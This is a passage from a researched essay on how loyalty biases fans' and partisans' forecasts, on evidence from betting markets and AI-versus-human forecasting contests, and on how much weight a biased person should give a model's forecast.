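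Simmons then entered a contest at the Wharton business school that required 239 such predictions over 16 weeks. He ignored his own intuitions and followed a statistical model that Cade Massey, his co-author on the fan studies, had built with the sports analyst Rufus Peabody. All his colleagues picked stronger teams significantly more often than weaker ones, and Simmons won. He credits the model, though luck can strongly affect the result of a single contest. The preference for stronger teams complicates the study of fans, because a supporter of a strong team may back it against the spread for the same reason a neutral bettor would. To measure the effect of loyalty, researchers have to compare a fan's bets on her own team with her bets on similar games between other teams.

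### What betting records reveal

Large betting markets record how people bet their own money, but seldom whom they wanted to win. Polymarket, an exchange for bets on world events, lists every trade on a public ledger under an anonymous wallet address. *Political Leanings in Web3 Betting* (Chen, El Saddik and colleagues, 2024) used the ledger to score 823 addresses that had bet on the 2024 presidential election. Bets on Democrats raised an address's score and bets on Republicans lowered it, with larger and more recent bets counting more. Most addresses scored near the middle.

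Chen and colleagues treat the score as a measure of political leaning, but a Democrat who expected Trump to win and bet accordingly would look like a Republican. Their check against opinion polls does little to rule this out. The ratio of Democratic to Republican addresses was 0.76, which is consistent with the polls, but so is any ratio from 0.70 to 1.73. They also found that Democratic-leaning addresses made more money on the 2022 Senate election and suggest that these bettors may have had better judgment. But the Democrats won, so people who bet on them out of blind loyalty would also have made money.

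*Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) covers more than 3.1 million Polymarket wallets. Groups of wallets linked to Harris and to Trump divided their trading among subjects more similarly when their election stakes were high than when they were low. Political preference may influence trading more when less money is at stake, which would fit what Morewedge and colleagues found about payouts. But the comparison covers only which subjects the wallets traded in, so it does not show that the two groups came to agree about the election. The paper also includes the caveat that buying a candidate's contract does not establish the buyer's politics or motive.

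The Kalshi data avoid this problem because Crane and Strumpf inferred traders' politics from their home areas rather than from their bets. Local partisanship changed the direction of bets far less than it would have if preference drove trading. This is evidence that loyalty was not the main driver of bets in that market, though people who choose to trade on elections may be less sentimental than other voters.

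A partisan bet can also be an attempt to help one's own side win. One trader lost millions of dollars backing Mitt Romney in the 2012 presidential election. *Trader lost millions betting on Romney* (Political Wire, 2013) reports that researchers who studied the trades thought the most likely motive was to make Romney's chances look better and so help his fundraising, morale and turnout. A person who bets for this reason may know that the odds are poor.

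Bookmakers' prices are indirect evidence about fans as a group. *National Sentiment and Economic Behavior* found that online bookmakers in Europe set odds on their own country's football team that differed from unbiased odds. Domestic bookmakers can profit by adjusting the price whether local bettors overrate the team or merely like backing it, so the odds don't show which is happening. Soebbing compared the popularity of basketball teams with the point spreads for more than 33,000 games, and found that bookmakers favoured home teams more when their arenas had been fuller than the visitors'. A full arena may also help a team play better, so such a spread is biased only if it exceeds the actual margins in those games.

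### False belief, loyalty and misforecast feeling

A fan may bet too much on her team because she overrates its chances, values loyalty, or misjudges how a disloyal bet would feel. Donkor, Götte and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Identity*, come closest to measuring the first cause separately. They asked football fans in Kenya and the UK to state probabilities and place bets during the 2021–22 Premier League season, both on their own team's matches and on similar matches where they were neutral. The sample included about 2,400 fans and nearly 40,000 bets, according to Murray (2024), in *What Soccer Fans Can Teach Us About Making Irrational Decisions*.

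Fans overestimated their own team's chances by 10–18% and put about 20% more of their budget on it. Using a model of how people spread money across bets, Donkor and colleagues estimated that the fans' stated beliefs could explain 30–44% of this extra betting. They attributed the remaining 56–70% to an aversion to betting against one's team, equivalent to valuing the winnings from such a bet 17–27% less.

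A discount of that size cannot explain why a fan would refuse a free $5, which would still be worth more than $3.50 to her if the team lost. The fans who refused must have had either a dislike of the bet that did not shrink with the payout or a much stronger aversion than average. The 56–70% is also whatever the beliefs in the model leave unexplained, so it may include fans' wrong predictions of how they would feel as well as loyalty. Neither Donkor and colleagues nor Kossuth and colleagues measured how much of it is a mistake.

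The difference affects what a forecasting model could correct. Suppose the fan is offered a free bet that pays $5 if her team fails to win, and she needs expected winnings of at least $2 to make up for the disloyalty. At her own 70% estimate of a win, the bet is worth $1.50 and she refuses, but at the model's 40% it is worth $3 and she should accept. Her refusal came from a false belief about the match, which the model's probability can correct. If she needs $4 instead, she will refuse at either probability. The model's probability can then show that her loyalty costs her $3 in expected winnings rather than $1.50, but not that loyalty is worth less than that to her.

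Now suppose that $3 of the $4 comes from her mistaken expectation that the bet would ruin her enjoyment of a win. She would be better off accepting, but no forecast of the match, however accurate, could show her that. She would need evidence about how people feel after hedging, which the Warwick experiment began to collect. UniDistance, the Swiss university where one of Donkor's co-authors works, similarly concludes from the project that correcting fans' beliefs would not by itself remove the distortion in their bets. It puts the resulting loss at roughly 0.5–2.7% of their betting budgets, which is modest if they are giving up that money to stay loyal.

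A better forecast may not correct a fan's false belief. Murray reports that the fans in these experiments stayed optimistic when they saw professional oddsmakers' forecasts. Even a fan who accepts the model's 40% forecast may refuse to bet against her team, so researchers who judge her beliefs by her bets could mistake loyalty for a refusal to defer to the model.

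## Are model forecasts good enough to correct a partisan?

A model's 40% forecast can correct the fan's 70% only if the model forecasts better than she does. The best tests are contests in which models and people forecast the same events before they happen. If researchers ask about past events, a model may already have the answer from its training data or find it on the web.

### Contests between people and models

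The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series of contests called FutureEval. Anyone can enter a bot, a program that uses one or more language models to research each question and submit a forecast. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers so the bots could not copy them. It then combined the professionals into one team and the ten bots that did best on the other questions into another. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

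The head-to-head score on such a question compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots gave 50% to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 61%, the score is about −20. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the average score for every round with professionals so far.

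| Round | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals currently lead the bot team by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. But the bot team contains only the strongest entrants. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. A person who consults an arbitrary bot shouldn't expect professional accuracy.

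Bots and people also compete individually in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats this as a tie, because luck matters a lot in such a short contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) also calls the contest close. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

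ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, built by Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

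Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first AI system to do so. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events. Questions about data series depend mostly on looking up figures and base rates, which language models do well.

### The 2024 baseline and the copied price

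*Not So Fast* is a rebuttal from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. It first objects that the superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions only once, in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating. The Forecasting Research Institute had already listed the age of this baseline among its caveats, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

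FutureEval collects new human forecasts every round, which partly answers the objection. Good Judgment itself cited the professionals' large leads there, but those leads nearly disappeared in the two 2026 rounds. But FutureEval scores forecasts at a single point in time, so it can't measure how much superforecasters would gain from discussing a question and updating their answers over weeks.

Good Judgment's second objection is that a model can score well by copying market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A price of 40 cents on a $1 contract implies a probability of roughly 40%. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

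Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price unchanged. ForecastBench reports results as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after adjusting for question difficulty, so higher is better.

| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
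| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models, which lack the tools that tournament entrants can use, did barely better than a coin flip when they weren't given the market price. When they were given the price, they still did worse than if they had copied it. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. With that many tests, a few forecasters would seem to beat the market by luck, and after Dominus corrected for this, none did significantly better.

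Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that these two don't need correcting because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it topped the leaderboard.

Dominus describes the forecasters as failing to beat the price they were shown, but ForecastBench scores them against the price on the day their forecasts were due, which was ten days newer, more accurate and so harder to beat. Measured against the price they saw, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than if they had simply copied it. The other 69 scored higher, though luck might explain the difference. Most systems therefore add nothing to a market price, though the best may add something.

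Good Judgment summarises a Financial Times test that had a similar result. An AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices.

### The 2026 World Cup

The most direct evidence for a fan comes from football, where several groups tested models on the 2026 World Cup as it was being played. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models forecast all 104 matches about a day ahead. They scored forecasts by adding up the squared errors for a win, a draw and a loss, so lower is better, and a forecast of one third for each result would score 0.67. The betting market scored 0.469, the best model 0.471 and the worst 0.483.

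No model beat the market, but the best one came so close that 104 matches are too few to tell which is more accurate. Each model's probabilities correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. Ding and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly restating the odds. That may be true of Claude, which cited the odds in every forecast, but Gemini mentioned them in only 12% of its forecasts and its probabilities were still close to the market's. The high correlations could also arise because good forecasters with the same information tend to agree.

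These differences are small compared with a hopeful fan's error. Suppose the market's probabilities are exactly right, and a fan adds 15 points to her team's chance of winning by taking 7.5 points each from the draw and the loss. Her expected score worsens by 0.15² + 0.075² + 0.075², or about 0.034. The weakest of the four models was only 0.014 worse than the market. Any of them would probably have improved her forecasts, unless she knew something the odds did not reflect.

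*WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) found that six models picked the right result in 63.9% of matches on average, against 64.4% for always backing the bookmaker's favourite. The models picked that favourite in 86% to 90% of matches. Each predicted between 8 and 14 draws, but 27 matches were level after 90 minutes. The models agreed so often that taking a majority vote did not improve accuracy.

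In Wang, Gui and colleagues' *WorldCupArena* (2026), the best of 13 systems was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the most common pick in a group of football fans, 68.3% for the bookmaker BetVictor and 65.4% for Polymarket. The comparison is rough because the forecasts were made at different times before kickoff and did not all cover the same matches. Still, the fans' result fits the earlier evidence. Most of these matches did not involve any given fan's own team, and partisan errors can cancel out in a mixed group, as they did among voters in 2008.

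### Correcting a forecast with a price

For a match with published odds, then, a fan can get about as good a correction from a bookmaker as from a model. She only has to remove the bookmaker's profit margin. Suppose a bookmaker offers 2.40 on her team, 3.30 on a draw and 3.00 on the opponent, where each figure is the total payout on a winning $1 bet. Dividing 1 by each figure gives 41.7%, 30.3% and 33.3%, which add up to 105.3%. To remove the margin, she divides 41.7% by 1.053, which gives her team a 39.6% chance, almost the same as the model's 40%.

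The odds also stay the same however she words her question, whereas a chatbot's answer may shift toward what she hopes to hear. But the odds come without reasons, while a model can list the injuries or past results that support its forecast. The two may not be independent, because the model may have used the odds to make its forecast. In that case, their agreement adds little evidence.

Election markets are a less reliable benchmark than football odds. In *Prediction Markets?*, Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang analysed more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 US campaign. Prices on the eve of the election pointed to the right outcome in 93% of markets on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) attributes much of the difference to the types of bet on offer. Kalshi and especially Polymarket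 had more niche bets, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech, and these were the least accurate. Once Clinton and Huang accounted for the type of market, Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly, though PredictIt remained more accurate.

These percentages don't measure calibration. An outcome priced at 55 cents should fail to happen 45% of the time, so an exchange with many close questions will have a low hit rate even if its prices are well calibrated.

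Clinton and Huang's evidence of inefficiency is more troubling. Prices for the same presidential contract differed between exchanges, and their daily movements were often only weakly related. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of a Harris contract and a Trump contract did not add up to $1, so a trader could in principle have profited whoever won. The presidential market was relatively accurate but less efficient than other kinds of market, with frequent price swings that soon reversed.

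A partisan should therefore not read much into one day's movement on one exchange. Comparing several exchanges over a week or two would help. But an inefficient price can still be useful to her. Democrats and Republicans typically put their own candidate's chances 15 to 20 points above even before that election, so a market price that was off by 5 points would still have corrected at least one side.

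People can also misread a price by treating a favourite as a certainty. Fortune (2026) reports that a candidate in Wisconsin lost in August 2026 after Kalshi's traders had given her a 95% chance. Kalshi's founders replied that 5% is not 0%, which is true, but only a long record could show whether Kalshi's prices are well calibrated. Polymarket had earlier encouraged this misreading on the morning of a Republican Senate primary in Texas, when it announced that Ken Paxton was "projected to win". Free Systems' *An agentic experiment in Texas* notes that he finished second. A supporter who saw only that announcement had no probability she could use to correct her own.

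### Questions without a market price

Partisans disagree about many questions that have no active prediction market, such as who will win a minor local election or what effect a new law will have. The scores of ForecastBench's baseline models that weren't given market prices suggest that a model might be of little use on such questions. But those models also lacked research tools, and a better-equipped system can do much more.

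In *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann (2026) tested model forecasts on the last 56 matches of the World Cup. They told agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro to search for team information but to ignore betting odds and bookmakers' predictions. Each agent named the three scores it considered most likely for each match. An agent that focused on news, such as injuries and press conferences, included the exact score in 23 matches, the same number as the betting market. A fixed list of common football scores included the exact score in 14.

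The market's most likely score was correct 11 times, compared with 7 for the agent's. The ban on odds was also only an instruction, so the agent may have seen them anyway. Still, this is reasonable evidence that a model with good research can get close to a market price without starting from one.

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compared three AI forecasters with the Metaculus crowd on possible threats to US democracy. The crowd gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign. Two of the AI forecasters gave 99% and 100%, because they had found a former vice admiral whose candidacy already met the conditions, and Metaculus then resolved the question as a yes. An AI forecaster also found a government contract that settled another question, which the crowd had put at 13%.

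In another kind of mistake, one AI forecaster gave a 98% chance that a state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while the crowd gave 3%. Bright Line Watch judged that the evidence behind the AI forecast did not meet the question's conditions, and it found three similar cases. On questions about 2027 and 2028, where nobody could argue that the event had already happened, the crowd and the median AI forecast agreed much more closely, with a correlation of 0.88 instead of 0.30. A partisan may find the facts a model provides more useful than its probability, because she can check whether they bear on her question.

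An ordinary chatbot may get the facts wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. A forecast that starts from a false account of a race is unlikely to be good, although these answers were not themselves forecasts. The contest results are therefore better evidence about purpose-built systems than about the chatbots voters ordinarily use.

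### Do models favour one party?

A model has no stake in an election, but it could still pick up a lean toward one side from its training. In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, three models in use in 2024, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Grok, all forecast a better 2025 under Harris than under Trump, which is grounds for suspecting such a lean. Grok expected GDP per person to rise by $802 more under Harris, and GPT-4o expected $388 more. Claude and Gemini declined to answer. Nobody can fully check these forecasts, because Harris did not win, and a gap between the Harris and Trump forecasts isn't necessarily a bias, since the candidates had different policies.

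*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared models' estimates of the 2024 candidates' popularity with polls. Many models put Harris's favourable ratings at 60% to 80% or more, when polls showed the public about evenly split. Their errors for Trump were smaller, 5 to 10 points, and changed direction depending on the poll. The study cautions against attributing this to ideology, because the models may have repeated a skew in their training data. Whatever the cause, a Democrat who relied on those estimates would have become more hopeful.

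Newer studies have found that models' political leanings depend heavily on the task. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked nine leading models how they would vote in 48 real Swiss referendums. Models tend to score left of centre on abstract political questionnaires, but their referendum votes were closest to centrist parties' recommendations. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026), by contrast, models played South Korean voters, and 97% of the simulated moderates voted for progressive candidates until the researchers corrected for bias. An election forecast based on the uncorrected votes would greatly overestimate support for progressives.

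Neither study asked models for the probability that a party would win, so neither shows that current models lean in their forecasts. The Bright Line Watch data bear on this only indirectly, but they show no consistent lean against the Republican president. The AI forecasters gave a 5% to 9% chance that his net worth would reach four times its earlier value by the end of 2026, while the crowd gave 33%. They also thought it less likely than the crowd did that his administration would order law enforcement to ignore a court ruling in 2027 or 2028. On some other questions they were more pessimistic than the crowd, but the crowd may have its own leanings.

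A direct test would compare a model's probabilities with the results of many contested races and check whether it overrates one party on average. Love and colleagues did something similar when they compared football fans' forecasts with the league average of eight wins. Good overall scores in a contest like FutureEval make a large partisan lean unlikely, but a small one could go unnoticed among questions about car deliveries and share offerings. Asking several models instead of one would not necessarily remove the lean. The four models that Ding and colleagues tested picked the same result in 92% of World Cup matches, and models that agree so often may also share errors.

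## How much weight should a model's forecast get?

A fan who trusts a model's forecast still has to decide how much weight to give it. The best weight depends on how biased she is toward her team, how much her errors and the model's vary from match to match, and whether the two tend to make the same mistakes.

### Deriving the best weight

Suppose each match has a right probability, the one someone would give if they knew everything knowable beforehand. The fan's error is her forecast minus that probability. Over many matches, her errors have an average of b, which is her bias, and a standard deviation of s_h. The model's errors have an average of zero and a standard deviation of s_m. C is the covariance of the two sets of errors. It is positive if the fan and the model tend to err in the same direction on the same matches, and zero if their errors are unrelated.

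If the fan gives the model a weight of w, she keeps 1 − w of her own forecast:

final error = (1 − w) × her error + w × model's error

The next step is to square this and average it over many matches. Her own squared error averages b² + s_h², because the lean and the scatter both count. The model's averages s_m². The product of the two errors averages C, since the model has no bias. This gives:

mean squared error = (1 − w)²(b² + s_h²) + w²s_m² + 2w(1 − w)C

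At the best weight, a tiny change in w makes no difference to the error, so the derivative is zero:

−2(1 − w)(b² + s_h²) + 2w·s_m² + 2(1 − 2w)C = 0

Solving for w gives:

w = (b² + s_h² − C) / (b² + s_h² + s_m² − 2C)

Bates and Granger published the version of the formula for two unbiased forecasts in 1969. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (Ihsine and Ihsine, 2026) gives a version for any number of forecasts, any of which may be biased. When C is zero, the model's weight is the fan's share of the total squared error.

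If a fan's forecasts are 15 percentage points too high on average, both spreads are 10 points and C is zero, the best weight on the model is 325 / 425, or 0.76. The mean squared error is then 76.5, compared with 325 for her own forecasts and 100 for the model's. Dividing these errors by 10,000 gives the amount each adds to the expected Brier score, so the weighted forecast is 0.008 above the best possible score, while her own is 0.033 above it.

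### Removing the bias first

She can do better if she knows her forecasts run 15 points high and subtracts 15 before she looks at the model's forecast. With b at zero, the best weight falls to 0.5 and the error falls to 50.

Moving toward the model is an inefficient way to remove bias, because it reduces the influence of everything in her forecast by the same proportion. With a weight of 0.76 on the model, she keeps 24% of her bias, or 3.5 points, but also only 24% of what she knows about the match. The remaining bias adds 12.5 to the squared error. Random error adds 64, compared with 50 under equal weights.

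The two methods can also lead to quite different forecasts for the same match. Here the model gives her team 40% each time.

| Fan's first forecast | Weight of 0.76 on the model | Subtract 15, then average |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47% | 47.5% |
| 55% | 43.5% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 32.5% |

A fan who usually forecasts 15 points too high and now gives only 40% must have seen something discouraging. Simple weighting does not account for this, so in the last row the fan and the model seem to agree.

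The invented ten-match season is an extreme case because the fan's errors were all bias and the model's were all spread. Once she subtracts her 20-point bias, her forecasts are exact, so the best weight on the model falls from 0.5 to zero.

Forecasters who combine forecasts by regression make the same correction by including an intercept, a constant that absorbs the average error, as *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains. The correction doesn't have to be exact. If the fan's true bias is 15 points, subtracting anywhere from about 5 to 25 points and then averaging equally with the model still beats the 76.5 she would get from the best weight alone.

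Correcting a bias that isn't there can add error. A fan with no bias who subtracts 15 points and averages has an error of 106, higher than if she had adopted the model's forecast outright. If she had put a weight of 0.76 on the model instead, her error would have been 64. *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997) describes this problem in business forecasting, where a standard correction for systematic error can reduce accuracy once conditions change and the old bias no longer applies, and suggests giving recent errors more weight. Football fans are fairly good candidates for a correction because their bias lasted all season, even as their discrimination improved.

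If the biased fan averages her forecast equally with the model's, without any correction, her error is 106, again worse than the model alone. Ihsine and Ihsine found a much larger loss from equal weighting in records of 145 software projects, though there the person was the better forecaster. Averaging a recorded human estimate of each project's effort equally with three statistical models raised the typical error by 90%. When they chose the weights from past errors and ruled out negative weights, the loss shrank to 4.5%. In three other sets of projects, where the models were closer in accuracy, every method of combining them helped a little on average, but the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

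### When the errors overlap

The fan's and the model's forecasts may be based on the same injury report or odds. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so C is 50.

| Case | Best weight on the model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors, bias left in | 0.76 | 76.5 |
| Unrelated errors, bias removed | 0.50 | 50 |
| Overlapping errors, bias left in | 0.85 | 92 |
| Overlapping errors, bias removed | 0.50 | 75 |

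When the biased fan's information overlaps with the model's, she should rely on the model more, because her own forecast adds less new information. She also gains less from combining the two forecasts.

People seem to neglect the overlap between a model's evidence and their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without predictions from an image classifier trained on X-rays alone. The classifier was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a statistically optimal mix of its predictions and theirs would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Yet seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. They gave the classifier too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the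 same image.

Counting the same evidence twice can make a person less accurate than having no advice, whereas giving advice too little weight can't do so by itself. When the classifier gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, although a correct calculation would have lowered them. Their accuracy fell in these uncertain cases and improved when the classifier was confident that a disease was absent. A fan also counts the same evidence twice if she takes a model's forecast as confirmation of her own when both came from the bookmaker's odds.

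She can also create an overlap by looking at the model's forecast too early. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) analyzes cases where a person shifts toward an AI's answer and someone then averages the shifted answer with the AI's. If the fan has removed her bias, her forecasts have the same spread as the model's, and she moves halfway toward the model's forecast before averaging, the model gets a weight of 0.75 and the error rises from 50 to 62.5. Writing down her own forecast before seeing the model's would prevent this.

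*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter form of independence on ten existing datasets, including medical diagnosis and deepfake detection. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides when they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than letting one person decide with AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. The procedure was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so some of the gain may come from the extra judgment rather than from independence.

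### A model that shares the bias

The derivation assumes that the model has no bias. If the fan tells a chatbot which team she supports and it leans her way, that assumption fails. Suppose the model shares half of her bias, so that its forecasts are 7.5 points too high. At the same weight of 0.76, the bias in her final forecast is:

0.24 × 15 + 0.76 × 7.5 ≈ 9.3 points

A neutral model would have left her with 3.5. The mean squared error roughly doubles, from 76.5 to 150.

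The best weight on the model's forecast rises to 0.83, because its forecasts are still less biased than hers, but the extra weight barely lowers the error. Even if she adopts the model's forecast completely, she keeps 7.5 points of bias. She would also wrongly believe her bias had been corrected, because she moved most of the way toward a forecast lower than her own.

If she first subtracts her own 15-point bias, the best weight on the leaning model is 0.39 and the error falls to 61, less than she could achieve with a neutral model if she left her bias in. A better remedy is to ask the question without revealing which team she wants to win. If that removes the model's lean, she can get the error down to 50.

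### When the fan knows something the model doesn't

So far the spreads have been the same in every match. In reality, a fan may know no more than the model about most matches but much more about a few, perhaps because she has just heard that the goalkeeper is ill. A single weight cannot suit both kinds of match.

Suppose she has removed her bias and has private information in one match out of five. In those matches her spread is 5 points and the model's is 15. In the other four her spread is 15 and the model's is 5. The best weight on the model is 0.1 when she has private information and 0.9 when she doesn't, and the mean squared error is 22.5 in both cases. If she has to use one weight for every match, the best is 0.74, which raises the average to 48. Most of the increase comes from the matches where she has private information, because she gives the model far too much weight there and her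 mean squared error rises to 125. In the other matches she gives the model slightly too little weight.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) found that people average their own prediction with an algorithm's at a nearly constant weight, whether or not they know something useful that the algorithm lacks. The paper calls this "naïve advice weighting." In the first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They followed the algorithm too much when their private information was valuable and too little when it was not, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

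Balakrishnan and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first showed people which inputs the algorithm used, without explaining how it used them. This reduced prediction error by 25%, because people could more easily tell when they had information that the algorithm lacked. The second steered people to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only for their private information, instead of averaging. This reduced error by 34%.

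The second remedy is for the fan to start at the model's 40% and adjust it for news the model doesn't have, rather than make her own forecast and then compromise with the model's. If she thinks the goalkeeper's illness lowers her team's chance of winning by 8 points, her forecast is 32%, and if she has no news, it stays at 40%. She needs to know what the model has already taken into account, so it would help if the model listed the team news it had found and when it had looked.

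*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* explains why asking for an adjustment can work better than asking for a complete forecast. A person making a complete forecast has to process all the public information again, and does so inconsistently. With an adjustment, the algorithm handles that information. The advantage of adjustment should therefore be larger when people make more random errors with public information, smaller when they make more random errors with private information, and absent when they are perfectly consistent. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

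Neither set of experiments gave people a side to support, and a fan's hopes could distort her adjustments to a model's forecast as well as a forecast of her own. She might overestimate how much an opponent's injury matters, or count her team's "spirit" as information the model lacks. People allowed to depart from an algorithm often do so without a good reason. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin found that company forecasters adjusted statistical forecasts far too often, although a planned promotion that the model had ignored would be a sound reason to adjust. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. A rule that lets the fan adjust only for a specific fact missing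 from the model's inputs gives her hopes less influence than an open invitation to disagree.

The radiologists also had useful information that the classifier didn't have. Access to the patient's clinical history brought their estimates about 4% closer to the consensus of expert radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless people learn to combine the AI's prediction with their own information properly, it is usually better to leave each case to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

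### What the formula needs

To use the formula, the fan has to know her own bias. *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin) reviews evidence that people readily recognise bias in others but not in themselves, partly because they look for it by introspection and much of it operates outside awareness. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), however, found partial awareness in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* They put 727 people through tasks that induce 11 well-known biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, and then asked how much each bias had influenced them. The answers had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.45 with the actual influence. But these people had just completed tasks designed to bias them, so the result may not apply to a fan who has supported her team for years.

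A written record would be more reliable than introspection, but match results are a slow way to measure bias. A single result is either 0 or 100, so it can differ from even a perfect forecast by 50 points or more. After 20 matches, the fan's estimate of her own bias would have a standard error of about 11 points, and it would take about 100 matches to bring that down to 5. Comparing her forecasts with bookmakers' odds is much quicker. If the odds are unbiased and as accurate as the model in the first example, 20 matches give a standard error of about 3 points. That is easily precise enough, because any correction from 5 to 25 points would help her. A voter who forecasts one presidential election every four years can't build such a record, but she could compare her forecasts for many state and local races with market prices.

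The fan also needs to know how reliable the model is on the specific question. A model's average score in a contest is a poor guide to its spread on a minor local election for which it found two old articles. If she puts a weight of 0.76 on a model whose spread is really 20 points, her error is 252, compared with 179 at the correct weight of 0.45. She still does better than the 325 she would get by ignoring the model, because her own bias is so large. A person with little bias who made the same mistake would do worse than by ignoring the model.

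In practice, people rely on impressions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21, with advice from an AI whose reliability some of them did not know. A participant who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher gave it about 3 percentage points more weight, and one who was 10 points more confident in her own first estimate gave it about 3 points less. Both differences are in the direction the formula implies, provided that confidence reflects accuracy. But a fan's confidence may come from the same hope that biases her forecast, and if so, she will give the model the least weight when her forecast most needs correcting.

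The formula also treats the fan's knowledge as fixed, but advice can change how much she tries to find out. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) analyses a rational person who receives AI advice and then decides how much more information to pay for. It proves that if only two outcomes matter, such as winning or not winning, advice never makes her final decision worse on average. With three outcomes, such as a win, a draw and a loss, advice can make her decision worse on average, because it may seem decisive enough that she stops looking for information that would have improved her choice. The two-outcome result also assumes that she interprets the advice correctly, which the radiologists did not do.

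## How much weight do people give to algorithms, and does unwelcome advice get less?

A fan whose forecasts run 15 points too high should give an unbiased, equally consistent model a weight of about 0.76. Participants in advice experiments seldom give any adviser that much weight, although they tend to give advice more weight when they think it came from an algorithm. Most of these experiments gave people no reason to hope for a particular answer, so they are better evidence about trust in algorithms than about how partisans react to bad news.

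### Algorithm appreciation

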